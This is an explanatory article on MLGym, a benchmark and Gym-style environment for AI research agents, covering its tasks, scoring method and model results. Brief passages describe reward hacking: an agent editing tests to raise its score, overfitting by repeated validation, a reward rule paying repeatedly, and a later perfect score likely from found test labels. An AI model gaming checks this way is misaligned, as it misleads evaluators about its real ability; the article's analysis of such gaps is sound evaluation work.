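# MLGym: Meta's environment and benchmark for AI research agents

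## What MLGym is and how an agent works inside it

MLGym is an open-source framework for testing and training AI systems that do machine learning research. It places a language model in a Linux environment with a task and, usually, some working but weak machine learning code. It then scores how much the model improves the result. The framework includes a benchmark of thirteen tasks, called MLGym-Bench, which range from classifying small images to devising a strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

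*MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the framework and the benchmark on 20 February 2025. Fourteen of the seventeen authors list a Meta affiliation, and two of those fourteen are also affiliated with University College London. The other three come from the University of California, Santa Barbara, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The title page also lists the University of Oxford but assigns no author to it. The first author, Deepak Nathani, did the work as a Meta intern.

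The MLGym team's long-term aim is an agent that reads the literature, forms hypotheses, runs experiments and writes up the findings, alone or under human direction. Their more immediate aim in building MLGym was to give researchers a convenient way to train language models to do machine learning work better. Several benchmarks already measured how well models handled this work, but none, they argued, made such training convenient.

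### Agents and the Gym interface

In MLGym, an agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. The scaffold, which the MLGym paper also calls a "harness", is the program that gives the model its prompt, its tools and its record of earlier steps. The baseline is the working but weak solution that the agent has to beat. A run is one complete session on one task, from first command to final score.

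The "Gym" in the name refers to OpenAI Gym, a 2016 software library for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. Gym defined a standard interface between the program, called the agent, and its environment. As *PDDLGym* (2020) describes it, the interface strictly separates the two. The agent only sends actions and receives observations, and the environment's `step` function takes an action and advances the state of the world. A second function, `reset`, starts a new episode. Since every Gym environment offers the same functions, a researcher can move a training algorithm from one environment to another with little rewriting. Gym became the de facto standard in the field, according to *Gymnasium* (2024), the paper on the library's maintained successor. MLGym's environments follow Gymnasium's version of the interface.

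In a classic Gym problem, a car has to climb a steep hill. The action is a push on the throttle, and the observation is the car's position and speed. In MLGym, the action is a shell command, and the observation is the text it prints. The state is the contents of a disk, including code, data, trained models and log files. The hill-climbing car is also one of MLGym's thirteen tasks. In that task, the language model edits and runs a program that trains a small network to drive the car, so the car's loop of actions and observations runs inside the language model's.

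### What earlier benchmarks lacked

By early 2025 researchers had several ways to test agents on technical work. MLE-bench draws its tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. MLAgentBench mixes standard problems with more recent research challenges. RE-Bench, from the evaluation group METR, has seven demanding research engineering tasks. SWE-bench consists of real bug reports from GitHub, and ScienceAgentBench of data analysis tasks taken from published papers. Nathani and colleagues compared them with MLGym on five features:

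| | Gym interface | Algorithmic tasks | Open-ended research | Flexible artifacts | Scaffold included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLGym | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| MLE-bench | no | no | no | no | no |
| SWE-bench / SWE-Agent | no | no | no | no | yes |
| MLAgentBench | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RE-Bench | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| ScienceAgentBench | no | no | no | no | no |

"Algorithmic tasks" require a new algorithm, for instance in reinforcement learning, game theory or logic. "Flexible artifacts" means that the agent can submit different kinds of output. MLE-bench grades a CSV file of predictions, which suits a Kaggle contest but not a task whose output is a set of trained game-playing networks or strategy code. The scaffold column matters for comparing models because, if each laboratory uses its own scaffold, a difference in scores may come from the scaffold.

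MLGym has all five features in the table partly because its authors chose which features to compare. The table has no column for human scores, which MLGym doesn't report. RE-Bench timed human experts on the same tasks, so its users can compare an agent's score with a person's. The "open-ended" column is also generous to MLGym. It credits benchmarks whose tasks the research community has not fully solved, and the authors fault MLE-bench because existing methods already solve most of its problems. But MLGym-Bench itself includes a Kaggle house-price dataset and CIFAR-10, an image collection from 2009. The Gym interface is the strongest of the five distinctions, and most of MLGym's design follows from it.

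### The four components

MLGym divides into agents, environments, datasets and tasks, each of which a user can replace without rewriting the others.

The agent component wraps a language model. It connects to model providers, trims the history that goes into the prompt, and tracks cost. The default agent is adapted from SWE-Agent, a 2024 scaffold originally built to fix software bugs.

The environment component starts a shell in a Docker container (an isolated system that runs inside the host machine), installs the tools and Python packages that the task needs, and copies data and code into a separate workspace. During the run, it executes the agent's commands and enforces file permissions.

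Datasets and tasks are defined in configuration files. A dataset can be stored on the local disk or on Hugging Face, a public repository of models and data. A task can use several datasets, and several tasks can share one, so a researcher can test an agent's method on data it wasn't developed on. A task definition names its datasets and adds an evaluation script, a software environment, time limits for training and, optionally, starter code. Researchers can set a task's difficulty by varying the starter code. A working baseline makes the task easier, while an empty file or code with planted bugs makes it harder. A series of these versions could serve as a training curriculum.

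Nathani and colleagues emphasize the separation of agent and environment more than any other design decision. They write that the two were entangled in MLAgentBench and the original SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent treated its editing and search tools as part of the agent, so anyone who wanted a different agent had to rebuild them. In MLGym the tools belong to the environment, which installs them at the start and produces documentation that any agent can include in its prompt. (SWE-Agent's developers have since made a similar separation.) MLGym users can therefore change either the model or the scaffold while keeping the other fixed. On their project page, Nathani and colleagues write that this separation also makes reinforcement learning algorithms easy to integrate. Such an algorithm needs an environment that it can call thousands of times and that has no particular agent built into it.

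### One turn of the loop

Nathani and colleagues print the full system prompt for the CIFAR-10 task. It describes the model as an autonomous machine learning researcher working at a command line. It then documents each tool, sets rules for the format of replies, and gives practical advice to read the baseline script first, not repeat a command that has just failed, and submit something that works before the steps run out. The prompt ends with a status line showing the current step (0), the steps remaining (50), the open file (none) and the working directory.

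On each turn, the model writes a short discussion of what it intends to do, followed by exactly one command. The prompt's example is a remark about checking which files are present, followed by `ls -a`. The scaffold extracts the command and passes it to the environment, which runs it in the container and returns the printed output and an updated status line for the model's next turn.

An agent would typically open the baseline script, change the network or the learning rate, run the training program, check the score and edit again. It can't use interactive programs, because the loop has no way to type into a program that is waiting for input, so to try something in Python it has to write a script and run it. A single step may take a long time, since training a network counts as one step. The environment interrupts a training command after 30 or 40 minutes, depending on the task, which also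 stops an agent from raising its score just by training larger networks. An average run lasted about four hours on CIFAR-10 and half an hour on the game theory tasks. After 50 steps the environment ends the run and submits the code as it stands.

In the reported experiments, the scaffold kept only the five most recent interactions in the prompt, each a command with its output. An accuracy measured at step 8 is therefore unavailable to the agent by step 14, unless the agent wrote it to a file or mentioned it again in a later turn. The limit keeps the prompt short and reduces its cost, but it makes long experiments harder to manage because the best configuration so far may no longer be in the prompt.

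### Tools and file permissions

The agent can run any ordinary shell command, and MLGym adds specialised ones, mostly from SWE-Agent. A file viewer shows 1,000 lines at a time, an editor replaces a range of lines, and three search commands look for files or for text within them. The editor checks Python files for syntax errors and refuses an edit that would introduce one. Agents rarely used the search commands, which account for 11 of nearly 7,800 actions across all runs. Two more commands handle scoring. The agent can run `validate` repeatedly to get its current score on the test set, and `submit` ends the run.

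MLGym adds its own tools for reading papers and keeping notes. One command queries Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and another downloads a PDF and converts it to text. The memory module keeps the agent's notes outside the prompt. It stores each note with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the note's meaning. When the agent sends a query, the module returns the two notes whose embeddings are closest to the query's. This helps with the short history, since an agent could save its best configuration at step 8 and look it up at step 40.

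Nathani and colleagues write that empirical results show the module's benefit on long tasks. Their evidence consists of example traces in which an agent retrieves its best earlier configuration and continues from there. They give no scores with and without the module, so the size of any benefit is unknown. The benchmark results don't help settle it, because the agents in all the reported experiments had only the SWE-Agent tools and the validation command. They also had no literature search tool, although Nathani and colleagues call both literature search and an experimental log crucial for surpassing the state of the art.

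An agent told to get the highest possible score could cheat by changing the test, so MLGym restricts what it can edit through file permissions. The environment copies local datasets into the workspace as read-only files, and the evaluation script is read-only too. The agent can read the script to learn the required format but cannot change how the score is computed. In the 3-SAT task, where the agent writes one component of a logic solver, the rest of the solver is also read-only. The agent works under an account without administrator rights, which matters because an administrator on Linux can override a read-only flag. If the agent tries to edit a protected file, the editor returns a message explaining the refusal, so that the model does not continue as if the edit had succeeded.

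The protection has gaps. For data on Hugging Face, the agent receives only an address and an instruction to use it. The authors expect a solution built on other data to fail the evaluation or score badly, but nothing blocks the agent from using it. File permissions also don't stop an agent from tuning its solution to the test set by running `validate` repeatedly.

### Training through the Gym interface

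In the February 2025 experiments, Nathani and colleagues measured the performance of five existing language models without training them. TorchRL, the PyTorch project's reinforcement learning library, includes a connector for MLGym and is the clearest example of what the Gym interface adds for training. Vincent Moens, one of the MLGym authors, worked on PyTorch's core libraries at Meta.

PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.libs.mlgym* shows the same loop from the trainer's side. At the start of an episode, the connector resets the container, installs the tools and places the system prompt in the history. If there are several tasks, it picks one at random. It then formats the history as a chat for the model, separates the command in the model's reply from the discussion, runs the command, and adds the output to the end of the history as a new message. If the connector finds no usable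 command in the reply, it skips the step. The researcher can set a penalty for such replies, but there is none by default.

The reward comes from a text search. The connector scans the latest message for a baseline score and an evaluation score, the two figures that MLGym reports when it evaluates a solution, and adds their difference to whatever reward the environment returned:

reward added = evaluation score − baseline score

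A score that is missing from the message counts as zero. In the Prisoner's Dilemma task, where the baseline earns 2.372 points on average, a strategy that earns 2.6 receives a reward of 0.228, the difference between the two. A command that only edits a file receives no reward, so the training algorithm has to determine which earlier edits contributed to a later reward.

The rule gives a reward for every evaluation, so an agent that validates one good solution five times collects the reward five times. It also treats higher scores as better, so it would lower the reward for improvement on the language modelling task, where the measure is an error, and on 3-SAT, where it is the time the solver takes. The connector doesn't adjust for scale either. A perfect classifier on CIFAR-10 could gain at most 0.503 over the baseline, while a modest improvement on the video game Breakout, where the baseline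 scores about 49, could be worth ten points or more, so Breakout would dominate in mixed training. In practice many tasks might produce no reward at all, because the text search matches only a metric named exactly "Score".

PyTorch's code looks more like a working demonstration than a finished training system. Its type annotations list only the Prisoner's Dilemma task, its episodes last 10 steps while the benchmark allows 50, and its container runs without a GPU. To train on all thirteen tasks, a researcher would have to write a reward rule for each kind of metric. Later projects that did train research agents, including *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) and Microsoft's *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling*, generated their own practice tasks and used MLGym to test the agents.

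## The thirteen tasks and how they are scored

The thirteen tasks in MLGym-Bench come from six fields, and each has its own metric.

| Task | Field | Metric | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (classify small photographs) | Computer vision | Accuracy | 0.497 |
| Fashion-MNIST (classify images of clothing) | Computer vision | Accuracy | 0.783 |
| MS-COCO (write image captions) | Computer vision | BLEU | 0.279 |
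| MNLI (judge whether one sentence follows from another) | Language | Accuracy | 0.525 |
| Language modelling (predict web text) | Language | Validation loss | 4.673 |
| House prices | Data science | R² | 0.880 |
| MetaMaze (navigate a grid) | Reinforcement learning | Average return | 15.734 |
| Mountain Car (drive up a hill) | Reinforcement learning | Average reward | 33.794 |
| Breakout (play a video game) | Reinforcement learning | Average score | 48.817 |
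| 3-SAT (speed up a logic solver) | Computer science | Seconds | 16.158 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Game theory | Average reward | 2.372 |
| Battle of the Sexes | Game theory | Average reward | 1.023 |
| Colonel Blotto | Game theory | Average reward | −0.248 |

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that a generated caption shares with reference captions. R² is the share of the variation in prices that a model accounts for. Higher scores are better on every task except language modelling and 3-SAT, where lower scores are better.

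The baselines leave very different amounts of room for improvement. The house-price baseline is a simple linear model, and an agent can raise its score by at most 0.12 because R² cannot exceed 1. The CIFAR-10 baseline misclassifies half the images. On MNLI, the agent starts from BERT, a 2018 language model, and looks for a better way to fine-tune it. The three reinforcement learning tasks start from a working implementation of PPO, a standard training algorithm.

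### Language modelling

In this task, the agent trains a small model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in web text. The agent starts from version 8 of modded-nanogpt, a public variant of the NanoGPT codebase whose contributors try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The data is a sample of FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The sample has 1.773 billion tokens for training and 100 million for validation. The baseline takes 20 minutes to train on two GPUs. The environment interrupts training after 40 minutes, so the agent can roughly double the training time, but any further gains have to come from changing the code.

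The validation loss measures how poorly the trained model predicts the 100 million validation tokens. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct token. Nathani and colleagues name perplexity as the metric when they describe the task, but their results tables give the loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the baseline's loss of 4.673 corresponds to a perplexity of about 107. The choice of metric affects the ranking because the ranking uses ratios of scores.

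### 3-SAT

A 3-SAT problem is a logical formula made of clauses with three terms each, such as "A or B or not C". To solve it, a program must find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause or show that none exist. The agent receives a solver that uses DPLL, a classic search procedure that sets one variable at a time, works out what follows, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction.

The agent writes only the rule that chooses the next variable. A good rule leads the solver to contradictions early, so it can skip large parts of the search. The baseline rule chooses at random. The score is the total time the solver needs for 100 randomly generated problems.

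Timings also vary with the load on the machine. In *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, the 2002 paper on which MLGym's ranking method is based, Dolan and Moré repeated their measurements whenever the solver's own timing differed from the wall-clock time by more than 10%. On MLGym's 3-SAT task, the best attempts of three of the five models are within about 1% of one another, so ordinary variation in timing could determine their order.

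### The repeated games

In the three game theory tasks, the agent writes a strategy as a Python function that takes the history of earlier rounds and returns the next move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player cooperates or defects. A player scores highest by defecting against a cooperator, but both players score poorly if both defect. In Battle of the Sexes, two players want to meet but prefer different venues. Both games last 20 rounds. In Colonel Blotto, each player divides a fixed number of troops among several battlefields. The larger force wins each battlefield, and the player who wins the most battlefields wins the game.

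The opponent is a fixed program, and the agent may read its code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the program switches at random between cooperating, defecting and reacting to the previous round. In Colonel Blotto, it distributes its troops at random. An agent that has the code only has to find the strategy with the highest expected payoff against that program, without having to work out how an unknown opponent is likely to play and respond.

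Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks therefore measure how well a model understands code and exploits a known opponent. The tasks provide little evidence about strategic reasoning between players who must guess each other's plans. The researchers plan to add tasks that hide the opponent's strategy and pit the agent against several opponents in turn, as Robert Axelrod did in his Prisoner's Dilemma tournament.

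### Validation on the test set

Machine learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts, one for training, one for choosing between versions of a model, and one for a final test. In MLGym, `validate` and `submit` both score solutions on the test set, so an agent that relies on `validate` scores is choosing between solutions using the same data on which it will be graded. This biases scores upward, because the top-scoring solution's lead is usually partly due to luck on those examples.

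For large test sets, the bias is small. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so chance typically moves the score of a 90% accurate classifier by about 0.3 percentage points. The luckiest of a dozen equally good classifiers would score about half a point too high, which is negligible compared with the improvement from the baseline's 49.7% to the best attempt's 89.5%. A bias of that size matters more for close rankings such as MNLI, where the best attempts of the top three models are within 0.8 points of each other. The house-price data is much smaller, so luck affects its scores more.

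An agent could avoid the bias by setting aside some of its training data and using it to choose between versions. The system prompt suggests building such validation sets, but it also recommends `validate`.

Some later scores on MLGym's tasks are too high for lucky selection to explain. *ML-AutoResearch* lists an accuracy of 1.0000 on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST for one of its trained agents. The best human-built classifiers don't reach perfect accuracy on either dataset. The agent more likely found the public test labels or exploited a flaw in the evaluation.

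### Best attempt and best submission

Nathani and colleagues ran every model four times on each task and report two results. The best attempt is the best score that any `validate` call returned in any of the four runs. The best submission is the best of the four final scores, including those from runs that ended without a `submit` call.

The difference between the best attempt and the best submission shows how well an agent kept its best solution. On MS-COCO, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best attempt scored 0.298, above the baseline of 0.279, but its best submission scored 0.125. The short prompt history may contribute to such drops.

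A model that does well once and fails three times gets the same credit as one that does equally well in all four runs, so neither result describes a typical run.

### From scores to a ranking

To rank the models, Nathani and colleagues needed to combine thirteen scores on different scales. Breakout would dominate a plain average, as it would under TorchRL's reward rule. Averaging each model's rank on the tasks would prevent this, but it would ignore the size of the differences and penalize a model that solves a task but ties with others. They instead chose performance profiles, which Dolan and Moré designed to compare the speed of optimization programs.

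The first step is the performance ratio, which compares a model's score with the best score that any of the models achieved on the task:

r = best score ÷ model's score (where higher is better)

r = model's score ÷ best score (where lower is better)

The best model has a ratio of 1, and the others have larger ratios. On Colonel Blotto, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best attempt scored highest, at 0.576, and Llama 3.1's scored lowest, at 0.043. Llama's ratio is therefore 0.576 ÷ 0.043 = 13.4.

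The second step takes the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. The best model gets 0, a model with half the best score gets 0.301, and a model with a tenth of it gets 1. Llama's ratio of 13.4 becomes 1.127.

The third step combines the tasks into a curve, the performance profile. For any threshold τ, the curve gives the share of tasks on which the model's log ratio is no larger than τ:

ρ(τ) = (number of tasks with log₁₀ r ≤ τ) ÷ 13

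At τ = 0, the curve shows the share of tasks on which the model had the best score. As τ increases, the curve rises by 1/13 each time τ reaches one of the model's log ratios. Llama's curve reaches 1 only at τ = 1.127, its log ratio on Colonel Blotto.

The final step reduces the curve to a single number, the area under the performance profile (AUP), an idea from a 2022 machine learning competition called the AutoML Decathlon. Suppose that the area runs from 0 to an upper limit T, and that a model has a log ratio of x on some task. That task adds nothing to the curve until τ reaches x, and 1/13 from there on. It therefore contributes (T − x) ÷ 13 to the area. The sum over all thirteen tasks is

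AUP = T − (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₃) ÷ 13

AUP is therefore the upper limit minus the model's mean log ratio. Llama's mean log ratio over its best attempts is 0.184, so with an upper limit of 1.2 its AUP is 1.016. The published value is 1.015. For the other four models, the same calculation gives results within 0.002 of the published values.

The formula in the MLGym paper has a lower limit of 1 instead of 0. This must be a misprint, since the area between 1 and 1.2 could never exceed 0.2, and the published values are all at least 1. The 1 probably comes from Dolan and Moré's basic profiles, which use plain ratios that start at 1. The logarithms of those ratios start at 0. *LLM-First Search* (2025) prints the formula with the same lower limit.

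The upper limit doesn't quite match its definition either. Nathani and colleagues define it as the lowest threshold at which every model's curve has reached 1. For the best attempts, that is Llama's 1.127, but the published AUP values fit a limit of 1.2, where the axis of their plot ends. The larger limit adds about 0.07 to every model's AUP and doesn't change their order.

### The penalty for failing

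A model that produces no valid solution, or none that beats the baseline, receives 1.05 times the baseline's ratio. On Mountain Car, the best attempt scored 96.335 and the baseline 33.794, so the baseline's ratio is 2.851. Such a model would therefore get 2.993, or 0.476 after taking the base-10 logarithm.

The penalty is mild. A model that fails has a log ratio about 0.021 higher than one that barely beats the baseline, which lowers its AUP by less than 0.002. The penalty also doesn't depend on how badly a model fails. On Mountain Car, Llama scored 18.692 and GPT-4o scored −215.776, and both received 0.476.

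Dolan and Moré wanted to avoid such penalties because someone has to choose their size. In their method, a program that fails on a problem gets an arbitrarily large ratio. Its curve never reaches 1 within the range that matters, so the ratio's exact size makes no difference. But AUP depends on every ratio, so each failure needs a specific number.

### How AUP depends on the comparison

Because each ratio uses the best score among the models compared, a model's AUP can change even when its own scores don't. If a new model beats the best score on a task, the AUP of every earlier model falls, provided the upper limit stays the same.

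A model's AUP can also be higher for its best submissions than for its best attempts when none of its submissions scored higher than its best attempt on the same task. In the published results, OpenAI's o1-preview has an AUP of 1.150 for its best attempts and 1.176 for its best submissions. The increase came mainly from Colonel Blotto, where the best score by any model fell from 0.576 among the attempts to 0.247 among the submissions, and the 0.247 was o1-preview's own.

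AUP values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers compare the same set of models. Even within one paper, *ML-AutoResearch*, the untrained Qwen3-8B model has a mean AUP of 0.89 in one table and 1.02 in another, though the task scores suggest that both tables describe the same runs. The tables compare it with different models and may also treat invalid runs differently.

The gap between two models is more stable than either model's AUP. Subtracting one model's log ratio from the other's cancels the best score and leaves only the two models' own scores. The same holds for a failed model, whose penalty uses the baseline in place of its score. Adding a third model therefore moves both AUPs by the same amount and can't reverse their order.

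Individual points on the profiles don't have this property. *Nested Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software* (2018) describes Gould and Scott's finding that profiles of more than two programs identify the one most likely to come within a given factor of the best, but don't reliably order the others. AUP avoids this problem because it uses the whole curve on a logarithmic scale.

### Where ratios mislead

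Dolan and Moré developed their method for comparing running times, which are always positive and have a natural zero. Game rewards have neither property. If the designers of Colonel Blotto had added 1 to every reward, the game and the ranking of strategies would not change, but Llama's ratio would be 1.576 ÷ 1.043 = 1.51, and its log ratio would fall from 1.127 to 0.179.

Scores near zero produce very large ratios. Llama beat the Colonel Blotto baseline, but its log ratio on that task is more than twice the penalty for failing at MetaMaze (0.511) and more than twenty times the penalty for failing at MS-COCO (0.050). Colonel Blotto accounts for nearly half of what the formula subtracts from Llama's AUP.

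The method can fail when scores are negative, because a negative ratio has no logarithm. The Blotto baseline is negative, so the penalty for failing that task would be undefined. The problem is absent from the published results only because all five models beat that baseline.

Even for scores that are always positive, the choice of metric affects a task's weight. On language modelling, the best attempt reduced the loss from 4.673 to 3.966, which gives the baseline a log ratio of 0.071. In perplexity, the same improvement is a fall from about 107 to 53, and the log ratio would be 0.307. The task would count for about four times as much if Nathani and colleagues had used perplexity, the metric they name in their description.

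Dolan and Moré valued performance profiles partly because a single problem has little effect on them. Changing the results on one problem moves the curve by at most 1 divided by the number of problems. Their test set had 68 problems, so the limit was about 0.015. With MLGym's thirteen tasks, the limit is 0.077, and a single task can change AUP by as much as 0.09. The AUPs of the top three models' best attempts are within 0.010 of each other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks just above Gemini 1.5 Pro, but without Colonel Blotto, Gemini would be clearly ahead.

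## What models scored

### The February 2025 experiment

Nathani and colleagues tested five models that were current at the end of 2024: OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Much stronger models have since replaced all five, so the scores show how models performed at that time.

Every model used the same scaffold, with the same 50-step limit, five-interaction history and caps on training time. Each model attempted every task four times, for 52 runs per model and 260 in total. The researchers set the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0 for every model except o1-preview, whose temperature is fixed at 1.

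| Model | AUP, best attempts | AUP, best submissions | Tasks where it beat the baseline | Tasks where it came first | API cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1.150 | 1.176 | 12 | 5 | $9.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.142 | 1.135 | 12 | 5 | $2.31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.140 | 1.125 | 12 | 2 | $0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.015 | 1.039 | 11 | 1 | $1.07 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 1.029 | 9 | 0 | $0.69 |

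The AUP values are as published. The last three columns are calculated from the published tables, and the two task counts use best attempts.

Subtracting a model's AUP from 1.2 gives its mean log ratio, which measures its average distance from the best score. For o1-preview the mean log ratio is 0.050, so the best score on a task was 1.12 times o1-preview's score, averaged as a geometric mean. For GPT-4o the factor is 1.58.

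The experiment can't distinguish the top three models. Their best-attempt AUPs are nearly equal, and the published tables give only the best of four runs, with no measure of variation between runs. Nathani and colleagues also calculated a Borda count, which awards points for each placing. It changes the order by putting Gemini ahead of Claude, although they wrote that it agrees with the AUP ranking. The count covers only eleven tasks, leaving out MS-COCO and MNLI.

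### Where the gap between models comes from

The gap between o1-preview and Llama looks more solid, at 1.150 − 1.015 = 0.135. But most of it comes from two tasks. When both models beat the baseline on a task, that task's share of the gap is the log of one score over the other, divided by 13. For Colonel Blotto, where o1-preview's best attempt earned 0.248 and Llama's earned 0.043, this gives

log₁₀(0.248 ÷ 0.043) ÷ 13 = 0.761 ÷ 13 = 0.059

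or 43% of the gap. Mountain Car contributes another 27%. On that task o1-preview had the best score of all, while Llama failed to beat the baseline and received the penalty of 0.476.

The other eleven tasks account for the remaining 30% of the AUP gap, and Llama beat o1-preview on two of them, image captioning and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The gap therefore mainly reflects how the two models handled a troop allocation game and a simulated car, rather than a general difference in machine learning skill.

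### Scores on each task

The scores from the best attempts are more informative than the totals. Lower scores are better for language modelling and 3-SAT, and "none" means the model produced no valid solution in four runs.

| Task | Baseline | o1-preview | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.497 | 0.857 | 0.895 | 0.840 | 0.733 | 0.548 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.783 | 0.920 | 0.945 | 0.916 | 0.927 | 0.876 |
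| MS-COCO | 0.279 | 0.135 | 0.298 | 0.131 | 0.176 | 0.294 |
| MNLI | 0.525 | 0.836 | 0.830 | 0.838 | 0.819 | 0.777 |
| Language modelling | 4.673 | 3.966 | 4.476 | 4.166 | 4.361 | none |
| House prices | 0.880 | 0.931 | 0.921 | 0.914 | 0.895 | 0.908 |
| MetaMaze | 15.734 | 34.986 | 48.562 | 27.859 | 7.823 | 26.744 |
| Mountain Car | 33.794 | 96.335 | 36.313 | 92.513 | −215.776 | 18.692 |
| Breakout | 48.817 | 63.518 | 35.017 | 71.389 | none | 58.870 |
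| 3-SAT | 16.158 | 13.652 | 15.728 | 14.360 | 13.676 | 13.793 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2.372 | 2.629 | 2.567 | 2.630 | 2.600 | 2.632 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 1.023 | 1.444 | 1.442 | 1.443 | 1.149 | 1.261 |
| Colonel Blotto | −0.248 | 0.248 | 0.576 | 0.249 | 0.047 | 0.043 |

Models beat the baseline in 56 of the 65 model-task pairs, or 55 when only final submissions are counted. This is a lenient test because any improvement counts, however small, and the agent has four runs to find one. Nathani and colleagues report that the improvements usually came from better hyperparameters, such as a different learning rate.

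Some gains were large, such as Claude's on CIFAR-10 and o1-preview's on language modelling. Others were modest. With the fastest 3-SAT rule, the solver took about 16% less time than when it picked variables at random.

The models did worst on image captioning. GPT-4o, Gemini and o1-preview never reached the baseline score of 0.279 in any run, though they started with working code that achieved it. Claude's best attempt beat the baseline by only 7% and wasn't its final submission. Llama, which ranks near the bottom overall, was the only model whose final submission beat the baseline.

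The top scores are nearly the same in two of the games. All five models scored between 2.567 and 2.632 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the top three in Battle of the Sexes were within 0.002 of each other. The agents had probably come close to the best possible strategy against a fixed opponent. If so, these tasks can no longer distinguish between stronger models.

### What the agents did during a run

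Nathani and colleagues counted 7,753 actions, about 30 per run. An average run had about 14 file edits (48% of actions), between five and six Python commands (19%), mostly to train or evaluate a model, and four calls to `validate`.

Agents tended to start by listing files and directories with shell commands, and then alternated between editing, training and checking the score. Some submitted as early as step 5, with 45 steps unused. Of the five models, Claude and o1-preview took the most actions, and GPT-4o took the fewest because it either ran into an error or submitted too soon.

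Agents took the most actions on the reinforcement learning tasks, which have the most complex code, and spent many of those actions reading files. They validated more often on the games and 3-SAT, where a test takes little time.

### How runs failed

Nathani and colleagues analyzed failures in 220 runs on eleven tasks. Their chart omits Fashion-MNIST and the Prisoner's Dilemma, where every run produced a valid submission, so failure rates over all thirteen tasks would be lower.

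Evaluation errors made up 75% of the errors that ended a run. Usually, the required file was missing or in the wrong format when the environment tried to score it. These are failures to follow instructions, and are little evidence of how good the agent's machine learning ideas were. Gemini was the only model that never submitted an invalid solution.

The researchers distinguish failed runs, which end in an error before obtaining any score, from incomplete runs, which end in an error after at least one valid score. GPT-4o had the most failed runs. Claude also had many despite its high AUP, since one good run in four is enough for a good score. Many of o1-preview's runs were incomplete, but it always obtained at least one valid score. Language modelling and the three reinforcement learning tasks had the highest failure rates.

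For Claude, Gemini and o1-preview, the second most common error was reaching the cost limit. The researchers infer that these models could have improved further with a larger budget.

### What the runs cost

Nathani and colleagues conclude that Gemini offers the best balance of cost and performance. They describe it as about 9 times cheaper than o1-preview, with 99% of its AUP, and repeat both figures on the project page.

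The paper's own table of token counts and prices implies a much larger difference in cost. Gemini used an average of 282,613 input tokens per run at $1.25 per million, and 1,633 output tokens at $5 per million. For o1-preview the averages were 368,898 input tokens at $15 per million and 60,704 output tokens at $60 per million. That comes to

Gemini: $0.353 + $0.008 = $0.36

o1-preview: $5.53 + $3.64 = $9.18

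which makes Gemini about 25 times cheaper. Google charged double for very long prompts, but the agents never used them, and even at the doubled price the ratio would be about 13.

The token counts may also be wrong. An output of 1,633 tokens is very little for a run in which the model has to write a discussion and a command at every turn, often with new code in the command. Gemini also hit the cost limit more often than any other model, which is hard to reconcile with an average cost of $0.36 if all five had the same limit. Gemini was clearly much cheaper than o1-preview, but neither 9 nor 25 is a reliable figure.

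The claim that Gemini has 99% of o1-preview's AUP is correct, but it overstates how well Gemini did because the models' AUP values are all close together. GPT-4o, which came last, has 87% of o1-preview's AUP. On a scale from GPT-4o to o1-preview, Gemini is 93% of the way up.

API prices also leave out the cost of hardware. Nathani and colleagues list average run times for eleven of the tasks. Running each once takes about 27 GPU-hours in total, so even at a dollar per GPU-hour, the GPU time would cost several times more than Gemini's tokens.

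### Training smaller models on MLGym-style tasks

The most detailed later results come from a project that used MLGym for its original purpose, training agents. Ziyang Cai of Princeton and Harkirat Behl of Microsoft Research first described the project in *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling*. *ML-AutoResearch* is a revised and expanded version of that paper.

To create the training tasks, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 propose machine learning topics, write a task for each, and search Hugging Face for a suitable dataset. GPT-5 also wrote the configuration files, a baseline and an evaluation script in MLGym's format. A GPT-5 agent then attempted each task. If the code crashed, the error message went back to GPT-5 for another try, and the researchers discarded tasks that still didn't work after a fixed number of tries. This left 555 tasks in the revised version.

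The researchers then had GPT-5 attempt these tasks, aiming for 256 runs per task. They kept about 34,000 runs, each with at least one successful submission, and used them to fine-tune Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. The Qwen3 models learned to predict what GPT-5 had written at each turn. This is imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning, because the models received no reward for their own scores.

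After this training, mean AUP on MLGym-Bench rose by 5.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model, 9.1% for the 8-billion model and 5.9% for the 14-billion model. *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling* had reported larger gains, of 9% for the 4-billion model and 12% for the 8-billion model.

The size of the gains is uncertain because results varied between training runs. When the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds, the 8-billion-parameter model's mean AUP rose from 0.871 to 0.910, with a standard deviation of 0.040 among the trained models. The 14-billion-parameter model's mean rose from 0.904 to 0.940, with a standard deviation of 0.035. These gains of 4.4% and 4.0% are each about one standard deviation. With only three seeds, this is only suggestive evidence of an improvement.

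### What the trained models learned

*ML-AutoResearch* also includes results for each task. The table below shows mean scores over three runs, before and after training. An invalid run counts as zero on most tasks.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
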